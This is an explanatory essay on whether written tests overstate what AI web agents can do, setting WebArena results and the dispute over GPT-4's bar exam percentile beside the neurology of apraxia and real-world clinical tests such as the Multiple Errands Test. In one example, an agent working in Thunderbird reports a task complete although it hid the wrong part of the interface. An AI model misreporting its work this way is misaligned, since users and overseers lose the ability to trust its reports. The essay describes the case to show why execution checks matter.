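# Explaining a procedure and carrying it out: do written tests overstate what AI agents can do?

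## What written tests and task tests measure

Researchers measure what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do mainly by asking them questions and marking the answers, or by giving them tasks and checking whether they complete them. Answers are easy to collect and mark, and much of what people say about AI abilities is based on them. But companies increasingly use AI systems to fill in forms, edit files and operate software, so buyers and regulators have to judge how far a good written score shows that a system can do the job. Neurologists face a similar question with ideomotor apraxia, a disorder of skilled movement in which some patients can describe how to use a tool but cannot demonstrate the movement when asked.

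In 2023, GPT-4 did well on a written exam, but systems built on it failed most of the tasks they were given on websites. GPT-4 is a large language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text of its own. When OpenAI launched it on 14 March, the company announced that it had scored around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated Uniform Bar Examination, a licensing test for lawyers in the United States that gives half its marks for multiple-choice questions and half for essays. In July, *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced 812 tasks on working replicas of everyday websites: a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and the back office of an online store. The paper's best system built on GPT-4 completed 14.41% of the tasks, compared with 78.24% for people.

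Martínez (2024) disputed the bar exam percentile in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, finding no published basis for it in OpenAI's documents. The percentile roughly matched a chart of February results from Illinois, where most February candidates are people who failed in July. He put the same score at about the 68th percentile among July candidates and about the 62nd among first-time candidates. He put it at the 45th or 48th among those who passed (the paper gives both), and at the 15th in that group on the essays alone. The researchers behind the original simulation rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but doubted the marking of the essays. GPT-4's total of 297 out of 400 was still enough to pass in every jurisdiction (Tech Brew, 2024).

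One result concerns law and the other concerns shop and forum software, so by themselves they cannot show that GPT-4 knew how to do the web tasks and then failed to do them.

Web scores have since risen a long way. The top score on the WebArena leaderboard, as reprinted in *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024), had reached 35.5% by September 2024. In July 2026 the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) gave 73.6% for a fairly small model with 27 billion parameters. In November the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) gave 73.9% for the largest model in NorthCUA, a family of open models for operating computers. That score is on WebArena-Verified, a corrected edition of the 812 tasks, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 71.6% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached 70.3%. The human score of 78% comes from the original edition, so the gap of about four points is approximate. The NorthCUA model's results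 were also uneven, with 83% of the store-administration tasks completed but only 17 of the 48 tasks that span more than one site.

*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), released in November, is a harder test of 300 tasks, on which the best systems reach 62.3%. The score is lower partly because the team discarded any task that a trial agent solved on its first attempt.

### Terms

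A verbal test is one whose score depends on answers or explanations in words. Examples include the bar exam and question-answering benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that researchers use to compare systems.

An execution test scores a system on whether it carried out the task, judged by the resulting state of the world, program or file. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* gives an example from the e-mail program Thunderbird. The user wants Tags view switched on and the Get Messages button hidden, with the settings saved on closing. Two attempts ended with a report that the job was complete, so a marker who saw only those closing messages would have passed both. But the first attempt had hidden the entire header containing the button, and a script that read the saved settings gave it 0. The second had hidden only the button and scored 1.

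WebArena marks tasks in two ways. If the task is to delete a scammer's reviews, for example, a program checks the site's data afterwards. If the task is to find out when the user last bought shampoo, the agent replies in words and a program compares the reply with a stored answer. The agent still has to find the date in an order history, but the marking has the weaknesses of text matching. In the audit *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), reviewers found that 21.7% of the WebArena failures they examined were acceptable runs.

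An agent is an AI model that acts in steps, using tools and seeing the results before it chooses the next step. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), gives much the same definition. In one recorded run, the NorthCUA model had to find a store's best-selling brand in the first quarter of 2022. It tried to select "Quarter" in a menu, but failed. It then opened the menu, which showed only Day, Month and Year, chose Month, and typed 1 January and 31 March as the start and end dates. It read the resulting table and answered correctly after 13 decisions.

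The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and lets it act. Many engineers call it a harness, and *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent as a model plus a harness. The scaffold matters a good deal. Kerboua and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 30.3% of their tasks in a generic browser scaffold with direct audio and video input, and 48.0% in OpenCode, a scaffold for coding agents.

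Elicitation is the effort testers put into prompts, tools and settings to get a system's best performance on a test. It affects written tests too. Martínez found that GPT-4 did significantly better on the bar exam's multiple-choice questions when the prompt included worked examples with step-by-step reasoning than when it contained only the question. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, made no significant difference.

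### One refund at four levels

To see how the tests differ on a single procedure, suppose an online shop lets customers return unopened goods within 30 days of delivery and refunds the price but not the shipping.

A system can state this rule when asked. It can also recognise the correct answer for a particular case. If the tester describes an order that arrived 34 days ago with the seal intact, the right answer is no refund. That takes more than recall, although the tester has already picked out the two facts that matter. At the third level, the system plans the steps in order (open the order, go to the invoice, choose the refund form, enter the quantity, set shipping to zero, confirm), and a marker grades the list against the manual. All three levels are verbal tests, and a system can get full marks on them without using the shop.

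Carrying out the refund involves problems that none of those questions covered. The agent has to find the right order among several under the same surname and look up the delivery date for itself. The software may have two similar buttons, one that sends money back to the customer's card and one that only records a refund paid by other means. If the page times out after the click, the agent must check whether the refund went through before trying again, or the shop may pay twice. An execution test is graded on the records rather than the agent's explanation. The records should show one refund, for the right amount, on the right order, with nothing else changed.

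Giving an agent a written plan helps show how much of a task's difficulty lies in carrying it out. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, tested GPT-5.5 this way on 165 selected WebArena tasks, 143 of which had written guides. For a question about best-selling products, the guide listed the report to open, the period to set, the dates to enter and the rows to check. With a limit of 25 steps, and after human reviewers had corrected the marking, the agent completed 57 tasks without the guides and 63 with them. Twenty tasks changed from failure to success and fourteen from success to failure, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = .392). The 102 runs that failed with the guides contained many scrolling loops, premature answers, invalid actions and half-finished forms.

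The effect was larger in *WebRetriever* (2026), where operating guidance raised the average success rate of a group of web agents from 21.1% to 29.2%. In both studies, most failures remained even when the agents had a correct plan. Newer models have since outperformed the ones tested, and the share of failures that a plan would fix may have changed.

### Knowing how, and failing to show it

Philosophers debated the gap between stating and doing long before AI agents existed. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle held that knowing how to do something does not consist in knowing facts about it ("knowing that"). His main argument was that if acting intelligently always required considering a rule first, then considering that rule, which can also be done well or badly, would require another rule, and nobody would ever act. He thought know-how was instead a disposition to act well across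 a range of circumstances. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in "Knowing How" (2001) that know-how is knowledge of facts. On their account, someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for them to ride. They rejected Ryle's regress because people use what they know without first contemplating it, for example when they turn a doorknob. They also separated know-how from ability, since a ski instructor may know how to do a stunt that she cannot perform. But they required that the person grasp the way of riding under a "practical mode of presentation", because someone who watches a cyclist and thinks "that is a way for me to ride" can know the fact without knowing how to ride. Critics have complained that this requirement brings back Ryle's distinction under another name. On either view, an agent's correct statement about refunds does not establish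 that it can issue one.

A failed test can mislead too, because the failure may not show that an ability is missing. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the actual use of it, which memory limits, distraction and slips also affect. Someone who gets lost in a long sentence still knows the grammar. Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to machines in "Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons" (2020). A machine may fail because it lacks a capacity or because the test put an unrelated obstacle in its way, such as a scaffold that cuts off long web pages. He urged researchers to equalise such constraints before comparing machines with people, for instance by restricting people to the responses open to the machine. The shop owner who wants refunds issued may care little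 about the difference if the agent never issues them under working conditions, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to conclude that the agent lacks the ability.

In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) make a different distinction, between formal linguistic competence (getting the words and grammar right) and functional competence (using language to reason and to achieve things in the world). They warn against inferring good thinking from good language. The bar exam requires more than grammar, so a pass is evidence of more than fluency, although the answers are still given in words.

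### Three claims that rest on a verbal score

People use verbal scores as evidence that an agent will reach a certain level, that one system ranks above another, or that an agent lacks an ability. The same score can be good evidence for one of these claims and poor evidence for another.

A claim about level is a prediction such as that an agent built on a certain model will complete 80% of a shop's refunds. To support it with a written score, a tester needs written and task scores from earlier systems on similar work, and some check that the relation between the two still holds for the new system. (Clinicians use the term ecological validity for how well a test predicts daily life.) The tester also has to keep the scaffold the same. In *CUA-Lite*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra on the original WebArena tasks through their own platform, at medium reasoning effort, and it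 completed 53.3%. That is 18 points below its score in the NorthCUA comparison, which used a different scaffold and the corrected tasks. The model's bar exam result would be the same in both cases, so a tester could not use it to predict which of the two figures to expect.

Predicting how systems will rank on tasks is easier than predicting their success rates, because systems can keep the same order on written and task tests even when their scores differ. GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, kept the same order in 2023. The chart that put GPT-4 near the 90th percentile of the bar exam put GPT-3.5 below the 10th, and on the early WebArena leaderboard GPT-4 scored 14.9% and GPT-3.5 scored 8.87%. A general claim needs many more systems, each with a verbal score and an execution score from comparable scaffolds, and a measure of how well the two orders agree. Even then, systems with close scores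 will be hard to rank. At a success rate near 70% on 812 tasks, the standard error of a score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 812), or about 1.6 percentage points. The 1.3-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on WebArena-Verified is therefore too small to show which is the better web agent, or to check whether a written test ranks them correctly.

Safety evaluators would often like to draw the opposite conclusion about a dangerous skill, that a system cannot do the task because it failed the questions. A single success would refute that conclusion, and failures support it only to the extent that the testers tried hard to get a success and would have noticed one. Both conditions have failed in practice. By October 2024, Steel.dev's leaderboard listed a score of 45.7% for AgentOccam-Judge, a scaffold around GPT-4 Turbo. That model is a later version of GPT-4, so some of the gain may be due to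 the model, but anyone who had taken 14% as the limit of that generation would have been wrong by a factor of three. Gan and colleagues found that automatic marking had counted between 9 and 14 completed tasks as failures in each of four GPT-5.5 set-ups.

To conclude from a failed written test that an agent cannot do a task, we also need a reason to think the task requires what the question tested. An agent that cannot recite the 30-day rule may look it up on the shop's returns page during the task.

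## How clinicians test describing against doing in apraxia

Neurologists have tried since about 1900 to separate knowing an action from carrying it out. Their examinations show how many other explanations a tester has to rule out before concluding that someone knows what to do but cannot do it. They have had many patients to examine, because apraxia is common. Stoll, Lorentz and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Apraxia* that it affects about half of all patients with a stroke in the left hemisphere.

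### Liepmann's interrupted plan

In 1900 the German neurologist Hugo Liepmann described a civil servant who misused objects with his right hand but not with his left. If the man had forgotten what the objects were for, he should have misused them with both hands. According to the clinical reference service MedLink, Liepmann made this argument in 1905 about another patient, who had severe aphasia (loss of language after brain damage) and could not make voluntary movements with the left hand. He reasoned that a failure of language or recognition would have affected both hands. The civil servant now seems a weaker example, because his two hands also worked against each other, which doctors today would call alien hand.

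Liepmann then examined 89 patients with brain damage, 83 of them paralysed on one side. He asked them to wave and salute, to mime actions such as playing a barrel organ, and to use real objects such as a comb and a pen. Those with damage to the right hemisphere rarely made mistakes. Mantovani-Nagaoka and Ortiz (2010) report in *Reviewing the limb apraxia concept* that 20 of the 41 patients with a paralysed right side, who probably had damage to the left hemisphere, had trouble. These 20 also did badly when copying movements, so their failures could not be explained by misunderstood instructions. Only about a quarter of the apraxic patients had difficulty with the real objects.

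Liepmann concluded that the left hemisphere plans skilled movements for both hands. On his account, someone who hammers in a nail retrieves a "movement formula", or knowledge of the movement's path through space and time. Learned patterns of nerve activity then turn the formula into commands to the muscles. A plan for the left hand also has to cross to the right hemisphere through the corpus callosum, the band of fibres that joins the two. Liepmann and his colleague Maas described a patient with damage there who could not write with the left hand, or even bring it into the writing position, although it was not paralysed. Liepmann inferred that the damage had cut the hand off from the plan.

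Liepmann named each form of apraxia after the stage that fails. In ideational apraxia, the patient cannot form the idea of the action and misuses real objects. In ideomotor apraxia, the patient has the idea but cannot turn it into the right movement, and fails at miming and imitation. (He also described limb-kinetic apraxia, a loss of dexterity.) Mengotti, Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2013), in *Selective imitation impairments differentially interact with language processing*, write that other accounts have replaced this scheme because it does not cover all the combinations of spared and lost abilities or explain the errors patients make. Liepmann also used "ideational" both for picking the wrong tool and for doing the steps of a task in the wrong order, and later writers have disagreed about which meaning to keep.

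Stoll and colleagues avoid the labels and advise clinicians to describe what the patient did on each subtest. The term "ideomotor apraxia" is still widely used, but it is safest to read it as shorthand for a set of test results. It does not identify the stage at which the plan was lost.

### The examination in order

The examiner first checks for ordinary causes of clumsy movement, which are weakness, stiffness, tremor, poor coordination and loss of feeling. If a stroke on the left side of the brain has weakened the right arm, the examiner tests the left hand. This safeguard is imperfect because these patients' left hand is also slower at fine work such as stacking draughts pieces, according to MedLink.

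Poor comprehension is harder to exclude because aphasia and apraxia often occur together. Most tests therefore begin with easy items. Some examiners also show a picture of the tool while naming it, so that a patient who does not understand the word still knows what to do.

Clinicians next test whether the patient knows the action. The simplest method is to ask the patient to explain how to use a pair of scissors, but a patient with aphasia may know the answer and be unable to put it into words, so clinicians use questions that need little or no speech. They may show four pictures and ask which one shows the tool being used correctly, or name three objects and ask which one people handle differently from the other two. For a typewriter, a piano and a stove, the answer is the stove, because people tap the other two with their fingertips.

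In the pantomime test, the examiner gives an empty-handed patient an instruction like "show me how you would use a hammer". Many patients use a body part as the tool, for example by rubbing a finger along their teeth when asked to mime using a toothbrush. *Pantomime of tool use* (Osiurak, Reynaud and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which healthy people also did this, in up to 30% of responses. Examiners therefore usually remind the patient to pretend to hold the tool, and count the error only if it persists. Mantovani-Nagaoka and Ortiz describe an experiment in which healthy people corrected themselves after this reminder, while patients with left-hemisphere damage could not. Osiurak and colleagues object that a patient with aphasia may miss the nuance of the reminder.

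Pantomime is hard to classify because it requires movement but is not a full test of execution. The patient mimes hammering a nail or cutting paper without doing either, so the examiner has no result to inspect and has to score how the gesture looks.

In imitation tests, the examiner makes a gesture and the patient copies it, so the patient need not recall the action from its name. Meaningless hand positions are especially useful because the patient cannot have learned them. *Clinical assessment of parietal lobe function* recommends them as a quick bedside test. They also seem less closely related to language. Mengotti and colleagues tested 57 patients with left-hemisphere damage and found that scores for imitating meaningful gestures, but not meaningless ones, correlated with scores for naming things and repeating words.

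When the examiner then gives the patient a hammer but no nail, showing how to use it is easier than miming with an empty hand, and having the nail as well is usually easier still. *Tool use disorders after left brain damage* (Baumard, Osiurak and colleagues, 2014) pooled 36 studies of patients with left-hemisphere damage, with or without apraxia. The patients averaged 66% on pantomime, 77% with the tool alone and 84% with the tool and its object. Healthy people averaged 92%, 97% and 97% on the same tasks. Examiners can make the task harder by asking the patient to choose among several tools or to solve a mechanical puzzle with unfamiliar ones. Patients averaged 68% on the puzzles and healthy people 85%.

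The examination ends with an everyday task of several steps, such as making breakfast. A patient may switch on a toaster with no bread in it or a kettle with no water. Damage in many parts of the brain can cause such errors, so they are weak evidence of apraxia in particular. Examiners most often leave out this task and real tool use. Of the 36 studies that Baumard and colleagues pooled, 25 used pantomime and only 14 gave patients a tool together with its object.

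The combination of passes and failures says more than any single score:

| The patient passes | The patient fails | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Description or recognition; use of the real tool | Pantomime and imitation | Turning a known action into movement without the tool's help |
| Imitation | Description, pantomime and choice of tool | Knowledge of what the tool is for or how people use it |
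| Pantomime and familiar gestures | Copying meaningless hand positions | Converting a posture the patient sees into a movement |
| Pantomime and use of the real tool | Recognition of correct gestures | Access to knowledge about gestures, with production spared |
| Single tools | Tasks with several steps | Planning, attention or memory for the sequence |

Few patients fit neatly into one row of the table. Mantovani-Nagaoka and Ortiz describe a study in which Cubelli and colleagues derived five such patterns from a model of how the brain produces gestures, then looked for them in 19 patients with left-hemisphere damage. Cubelli's group found four of the five patterns, in six of the patients.

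### Patients FP and LS

*Knowing how to do it or doing it?* (Valério, Santana and colleagues, 2021) describes two Portuguese patients who failed opposite halves of the examination. FP was a 59-year-old businessman with a degenerative disease that was gradually impairing his language. He still lived independently and was trying to keep running a company with five employees. LS, also 59, had damage to the corpus callosum and the left frontal and parietal lobes after blood vessels in her brain narrowed around the time of tumour surgery. The team compared them with ten healthy volunteers, nine women and one man, of similar age and education.

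| Test | FP | LS | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miming a tool's use on request | 26% (17 tools) | 84% (19 tools) | 89% |
| Showing its use with the tool in hand | 76% (17 tools) | 100% (16 tools) | 96% |
| Odd one out by how people handle the objects | 86% (12 of 14) | 38% (5 of 13) | 80% |
| Odd one out by what the objects are for | 81% (13 of 16) | 100% (12 of 12) | 87% |

A trained rater scored each gesture from video, giving one point for a correct gesture, half a point for a small error or a successful second attempt, and nothing for a gesture that was unrecognisable or used a body part as the tool. FP got full marks for four of the 17 mimes and half a point for the pen. For a hammer, he swung his arm with his hand open. For a corkscrew, he pointed his index finger and turned his whole hand in a circle parallel to the table, then made a fist and raised his arm. He then explained correctly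 that one twists the tip in and squeezes the handles to pull out the cork. He also described putting his fingers through the two holes of a pair of scissors, but mimed using them by pinching his thumb and forefinger like tweezers.

LS made three errors in 19 mimes. She mimed a screwdriver when asked for a wrench, and got the hand position or movement wrong for a hairbrush and a stapler. But when she had to say which of three objects people handle differently from the other two, she got five of 13 questions right, and guessing would get about four. She understood the format, because she got every question right when the odd one out depended on what the objects were for.

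LS passed the mime test but failed the questions, and FP did the reverse, so the results can't be explained simply by one test being harder than the other. Valério and colleagues conclude that the brain can produce a tool gesture by at least two routes, much as a reader can recognise a familiar word whole or sound it out. One route draws on knowledge of how people handle the tool. The other bypasses that knowledge and relies on the object's shape, habit and other memories of the object.

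The evidence is stronger for FP's half than for LS's. FP scored far below the controls on miming, and the difference between his two scores was much larger than theirs (p < .001). The same comparison for LS was barely significant on a one-tailed test (p = .048), and each question on her handling test was worth almost eight percentage points. The paper also gives her score as 31% in a second analysis of the 13 questions that both patients answered, although these appear to be the same 13 on which she scored 38%. Judging a difference between two scores from one person is also a statistical problem, and ten controls are few for the purpose.

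The team scored knowledge with odd-one-out questions that used words. FP's 86% comes from those questions, and the explanations of the corkscrew and the scissors are only examples. In a brain-imaging study that Valério and colleagues discuss, the word version of this test mainly engaged temporal and frontal regions, some of which overlap with LS's damage, while the picture version engaged the left inferior parietal lobe, which FP's disease had thinned. With pictures, FP might therefore have done worse and LS better. Both patients' health declined during the study and they asked to stop, so the team could not check further.

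FP also had gaps in his knowledge of objects, in addition to his trouble carrying out actions. He said he did not know what a wrench was, and he scored below the controls on a picture test of general knowledge about objects. He named 60% of object drawings (controls 94%), but most of his naming errors seem to have been trouble finding words. Shown a crown, for example, he said that kings wore it on their heads.

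### Most patients fail both tests

FP fits the popular description of apraxia, knowing what to do but being unable to do it, reasonably well, but many patients with ideomotor apraxia also fail the knowledge questions. Valério and colleagues even use failure on both tests as their criterion for the classic disorder. They compared FP and LS with two such patients from their earlier work. JT scored 52% on pantomime and 62% on the handling questions, and AB scored 21% and 69%. Both did much better on questions about what tools are for (83% and 92%) and with the tool in hand (94% and 95%). They had partly lost both their knowledge of how people move a tool and their ability to pantomime the movement.

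Few published cases show a clear split between describing tool use and carrying it out. Valério and colleagues cite one earlier patient, GW, who resembled FP and could explain tool movements in detail but could not mime them. They cite another, Case 5, who resembled LS.

Language loss makes it even rarer for a patient to fit the popular description of apraxia, able to explain an action but not perform it. Mengotti and colleagues cite an old series of 415 patients in which 42 of the 47 with ideomotor apraxia also had aphasia, so most of them would have struggled to describe anything fluently. In a later series of 699 patients, 149 had aphasia without apraxia and only 10 had apraxia without aphasia.

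The brain regions involved in speech and skilled movement lie side by side, and a single stroke often damages both, so these figures do not show that the two abilities depend on one mechanism. Even a few patients with only one of the two deficits are a reason to think that a person can lose one ability and keep the other. For a doctor judging what a new patient has probably lost, the group figures are a better guide than those few cases. Someone who cannot mime using a hammer may well have trouble with the knowledge questions too, and the doctor has to ask those questions to find out.

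### Failing on request and managing at home

Some patients can make a movement spontaneously but not on request. The English neurologist John Hughlings Jackson drew attention to this in 1861, in patients asked to stick out their tongues. *The Representation of Objects in Apraxia* (Canzano, Scandola and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a patient who waves goodbye when leaving but cannot wave when an examiner asks. Neurologists call this the automatic-voluntary dissociation.

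One explanation is that real situations supply cues that an examination lacks. A person at the door sees someone leaving, and a person holding a toothbrush feels its handle and sees the bristles. In an examination, the patient has to produce the movement deliberately and from memory, for an observer. MedLink cites a study in which patients with brain damage made more errors with a single object, such as a postage stamp to stick on, than with a related set, such as a candle, its holder and a match. Using the set took more steps, but each object may have helped prompt the next action.

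A patient of Rapcsak and colleagues was severely impaired at miming tool use with his left hand, yet he lived alone, made repairs around the house and built model aeroplanes with that hand. A stroke had destroyed almost all of his left hemisphere and paralysed his right side. Gainotti (2021), in *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language and Other Brain Asymmetries?*, reports that Rapcsak's team proposed that the right hemisphere can carry out familiar routines when the objects and the setting prompt them, but depends on the left to produce such movements out of context or to learn new ones. Gainotti considers the clinical evidence for this role suggestive but not very strong, since much of it consists of isolated observations.

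*Intermittent Alien Hand Syndrome and Callosal Apraxia in Multiple Sclerosis* describes the reverse case, a woman, DA, who carried out actions correctly on request and lost control of her hand only in everyday life. An examination made up only of requests would have missed her problem.

FP went to the clinic about his speech, reading and writing. Neither he nor his wife had noticed any difficulty with objects. A clinician who saw only his 26% on pantomime would have expected a much more disabled man, so a test on request can understate what someone manages at home. But FP also scored 76% with real tools in his hand, where the controls scored 96%, so the examination may have picked up a mild problem that the couple had overlooked. Some patients are unaware of their errors, according to Stoll and colleagues, so their own accounts can overstate what they manage. Canzano and colleagues note that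 patients' symptoms are often reported only after they have left hospital. Several studies link poor apraxia scores to dependence on others across groups of patients, but predicting this for one person is much harder.

### What pantomime measures

Researchers have relied on pantomime for decades and still disagree about what a failure means. The traditional view, which descends from Liepmann's movement formulae, is that the brain stores a gesture, called an engram, for each familiar tool. The engram for a hammer would specify the grip and the swing from the elbow. On this view, pantomime is an ideal test because the patient has to rely on the engram with no help from the tool. A bad mime means that the engram is damaged or that the patient can't retrieve it.

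Osiurak and colleagues argue against engrams from a review of lesion, imaging and behavioural studies. Patients who mime tool use badly also tend to do badly with unfamiliar tools, for which they could not have stored a gesture. They often choose the wrong tool as well, and choosing a tool doesn't require knowing how to move it. They often make grip errors when miming but rarely when using real tools, which would be strange if both relied on the same stored grip.

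Other researchers regard pantomime as communication. People hardly ever mime tool use in daily life except to convey an idea, such as asking for a tool whose name they have forgotten. They exaggerate the movement, as a teacher might. When miming toothbrushing, healthy people often use a finger as the brush because an observer will recognise it. On this account, a patient may mime badly because they struggle to convey meaning, and still use tools well. This account has trouble explaining why poor pantomime and poor tool use go together in patients with left-hemisphere damage. Osiurak and colleagues also found that damage to area PF, a small region of the left inferior parietal lobe, accompanied failures of both.

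Some researchers accept both accounts and hold that pantomime requires a stored gesture and the skill to communicate it. Stoll and colleagues describe a stroke study that fits this view, in which errors in the communicative side of pantomime were associated with damage to the inferior frontal lobe, and errors in the movement itself with damage to the inferior parietal lobe. Another proposal is that pantomime overloads working memory, because the patient has to keep an absent tool and object in mind while inventing a movement to suit them. One patient in the review by Baumard and colleagues scored 60% on pantomime and 100% with the tool in hand, which fits this proposal.

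Osiurak and colleagues favour an explanation they call technical reasoning. To cut an apple, a person works out what the blade has to do from the sharpness of the knife and the softness of the apple, and imagines the result. The motor system then finds a hand movement that will produce it. This requires no stored gesture, and the same reasoning works for a tool the person has never seen. A patient whose reasoning is damaged may make a good movement for the wrong mechanical action. Tests in which patients choose and use unfamiliar tools can reveal this, but pantomime cannot, because the examiner sees only the hand.

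This theory explains the link with unfamiliar tools better than the engram theory does, but it has gaps. In brain scans of healthy people, area PF was active when they mimed in response to words but not in response to pictures or real tools, and Osiurak and colleagues say they have no satisfactory explanation. FP is also a difficult case for the theory, because he made the wrong movement even though he could describe what a corkscrew does to a cork, which suggests he understood the mechanics. A defender could reply that he was recalling a fact about corkscrews in words and had not worked out the action. Testing him with unfamiliar tools, for which he would have no ready description, would help decide between the two readings.

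## How well clinical test scores predict daily life

FP managed better at home than his pantomime score suggested, but some patients do well in the clinic and badly outside it. *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (Shallice and Burgess, 1991) describes three people whose head injuries had damaged their frontal lobes. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on various tests meant to reveal frontal lobe damage. Yet all three had severe difficulty when they had to do several fairly simple tasks in 15 to 30 minutes and organise the work themselves.

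In most clinical tests, the examiner chooses each task, explains it and says when to stop, so a patient can pass without having to decide what to do next. According to Antoniak, Clores and colleagues (2019), in *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test*, Shallice and Burgess pointed out that such tests rarely require anyone to plan for more than a few minutes or to manage competing tasks.

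### Six small tasks and a shopping trip

Shallice and Burgess used two tests that leave this decision to the patient. In one of them, the Six Elements Test, the patient has three kinds of simple task, each in two parts. The version in *The Behavioral and Cognitive Executive Disorders of Stroke* uses picture naming, arithmetic and dictation. Time is short, and a rule restricts switching, typically by forbidding the patient to do both parts of one kind in a row. The score depends on how many of the six parts the patient attempts within the rules, so someone who spends the whole time on arithmetic does badly even if every answer is correct.

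The Multiple Errands Test is carried out in real shops. In the original version, patients went to a shopping street near a London hospital, where they had to buy things such as a brown loaf, collect the information needed for a postcard and spend as little money as possible. Antoniak and colleagues wrote a version for large department stores. The examiner first checks that the store stocks everything on the list, then goes through the errands and rules with the participant and answers questions. The participant carries the list on a clipboard, a pen, a phone and a ten-dollar bill. Some errands are purchases, some require the participant to find and write down information, and one is to meet the examiner at a set place ten minutes after the start. The examiner follows closely, takes notes and answers any request for help with "I'll leave that up to you" or "Do your best". Afterwards, the examiner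 asks the participant about any errors.

Shallice and Burgess sorted the errors into four kinds: inefficiencies, rule breaks, interpretation failures and task failures. An inefficiency is a failure to use a better approach, such as going back to a shop for something the patient could have bought on the first visit. An interpretation failure is a misunderstanding of what an errand requires, and a task failure is an errand that the patient skips or does not complete satisfactorily.

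The three patients typically spent too long on single tasks. Shallice and Burgess could rule out poor memory and lack of motivation as explanations. They argued that the patients formed intentions normally but could not reactivate them after a delay unless they could see a reminder. A sheet of sums reminds a person to do the sums, but not to move on to the pictures. In an ordinary test, the examiner tells the person when to move on.

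Another patient, LG, had such a lapse when researchers asked him to walk from the centre of his home town to his workplace. He started on the correct route, then turned off towards a place where he had worked for 25 years. When he arrived, he could say where he should have been. Frequent reminders to recall the destination solved the problem, according to the review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*.

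Morady and Humphreys, in *Multiple task demands in action disorganization syndrome*, compared doing with instructing more directly. Their two patients had trouble carrying out everyday tasks, but did better when they told the examiner what to do. The patients also performed better themselves when they didn't have to rely on their own plan of the task, or had less need to watch for errors. However, instructing someone is easier than describing a task from memory, since the patient can presumably see how far the other person has got.

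Shallice and Burgess tested only three patients and nine healthy people on the errands. Alderman, Burgess and colleagues (2003), in *Ecological validity of a simplified version of the multiple errands shopping test*, tried a simpler version on a broader group of neurological patients and 46 healthy people. The patients did worse, even after the team allowed for differences in IQ. Many patients passed traditional tests of frontal lobe function but failed the errands, and these patients tended to have problems with planning and self-control in everyday life. Some failed mainly by breaking rules and others by not completing the tasks. Alderman and colleagues suggest that the two common causes were poor memory and trouble getting started. The explanation for the three original patients may therefore not apply to other patients who fail the test.

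In *Impaired behavior on real-world tasks following damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, Tranel and colleagues (2007) gave close copies of both tests to nine patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, a group known for serious trouble in everyday life. On conventional tests, these patients did about as well as patients with damage elsewhere in the brain. In a shopping mall, they made more errors than either healthy people or patients with damage outside the front of the brain. On the Six Elements Test, they attempted an average of 3.7 tasks, compared with 4.9 for healthy people. This difference was not statistically significant (p = .126), but a study with nine patients could easily miss a real one.

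Tranel and colleagues doubted that the two tests add enough to the conventional ones to justify the time they take in routine practice. *Virtual Reality for Enhanced Ecological Validity and Experimental Control in the Clinical, Affective and Social Neurosciences* adds that testing in real shops can require transport and the consent of local businesses. Such testing is also hard to standardise. Clinicians have had to write a new list of errands for each site, so scores from different sites are hard to compare.

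### Predicting daily life and resembling it

Ecological validity, or how well a test reflects life outside it, covers two properties. Veridicality is how well the scores predict what people do in daily life, and verisimilitude is how closely the test resembles daily life. Part B of the Trail Making Test has some veridicality, even though its task is artificial. The patient draws a line from 1 to A, then to 2, then to B, and so on. *Examination of Variables That May Affect the Relationship Between Cognition and Functional Status* (McAlister, Schmitter-Edgecombe and Lamb, 2016), a meta-analysis of people with mild cognitive impairment, found this test to be a strong predictor of everyday functioning. Mild cognitive impairment is a decline in memory or thinking that falls short of dementia. The Multiple Errands Test has verisimilitude by design, because the patient goes shopping.

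*The case for the development and use of "ecologically valid" measures of executive function* (Burgess, Alderman and colleagues, 2006) recommends designing tests by starting from everyday activities. Burgess and colleagues argue that many standard tests of executive function (planning, switching between tasks and controlling one's own behaviour) adapt procedures from older research with quite different aims. Clinicians can more easily see what a failure implies for a patient's life when the test represents an everyday activity. The drawback is that an activity such as a shopping trip involves many abilities at once. Antoniak and colleagues accept that laboratory tasks isolate a particular mental process more precisely. They regard the errands test as a way to observe the effects of executive problems, rather than a measure of executive function itself.

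Resemblance can be judged by looking at the test, but only data on both the test and daily life can establish prediction.

### What a 23% share means for one person

McAlister and colleagues found that cognitive measures explained 23% of the variance in everyday functioning on average. This means that the best straight-line prediction of each person's functioning from their scores would have squared errors 23% smaller than guessing the group average for everyone. *Development of a model on factors affecting instrumental activities of daily living* gives the meta-analysis's figures by type of test as 37% for executive function, 33% for attention and 23% for memory.

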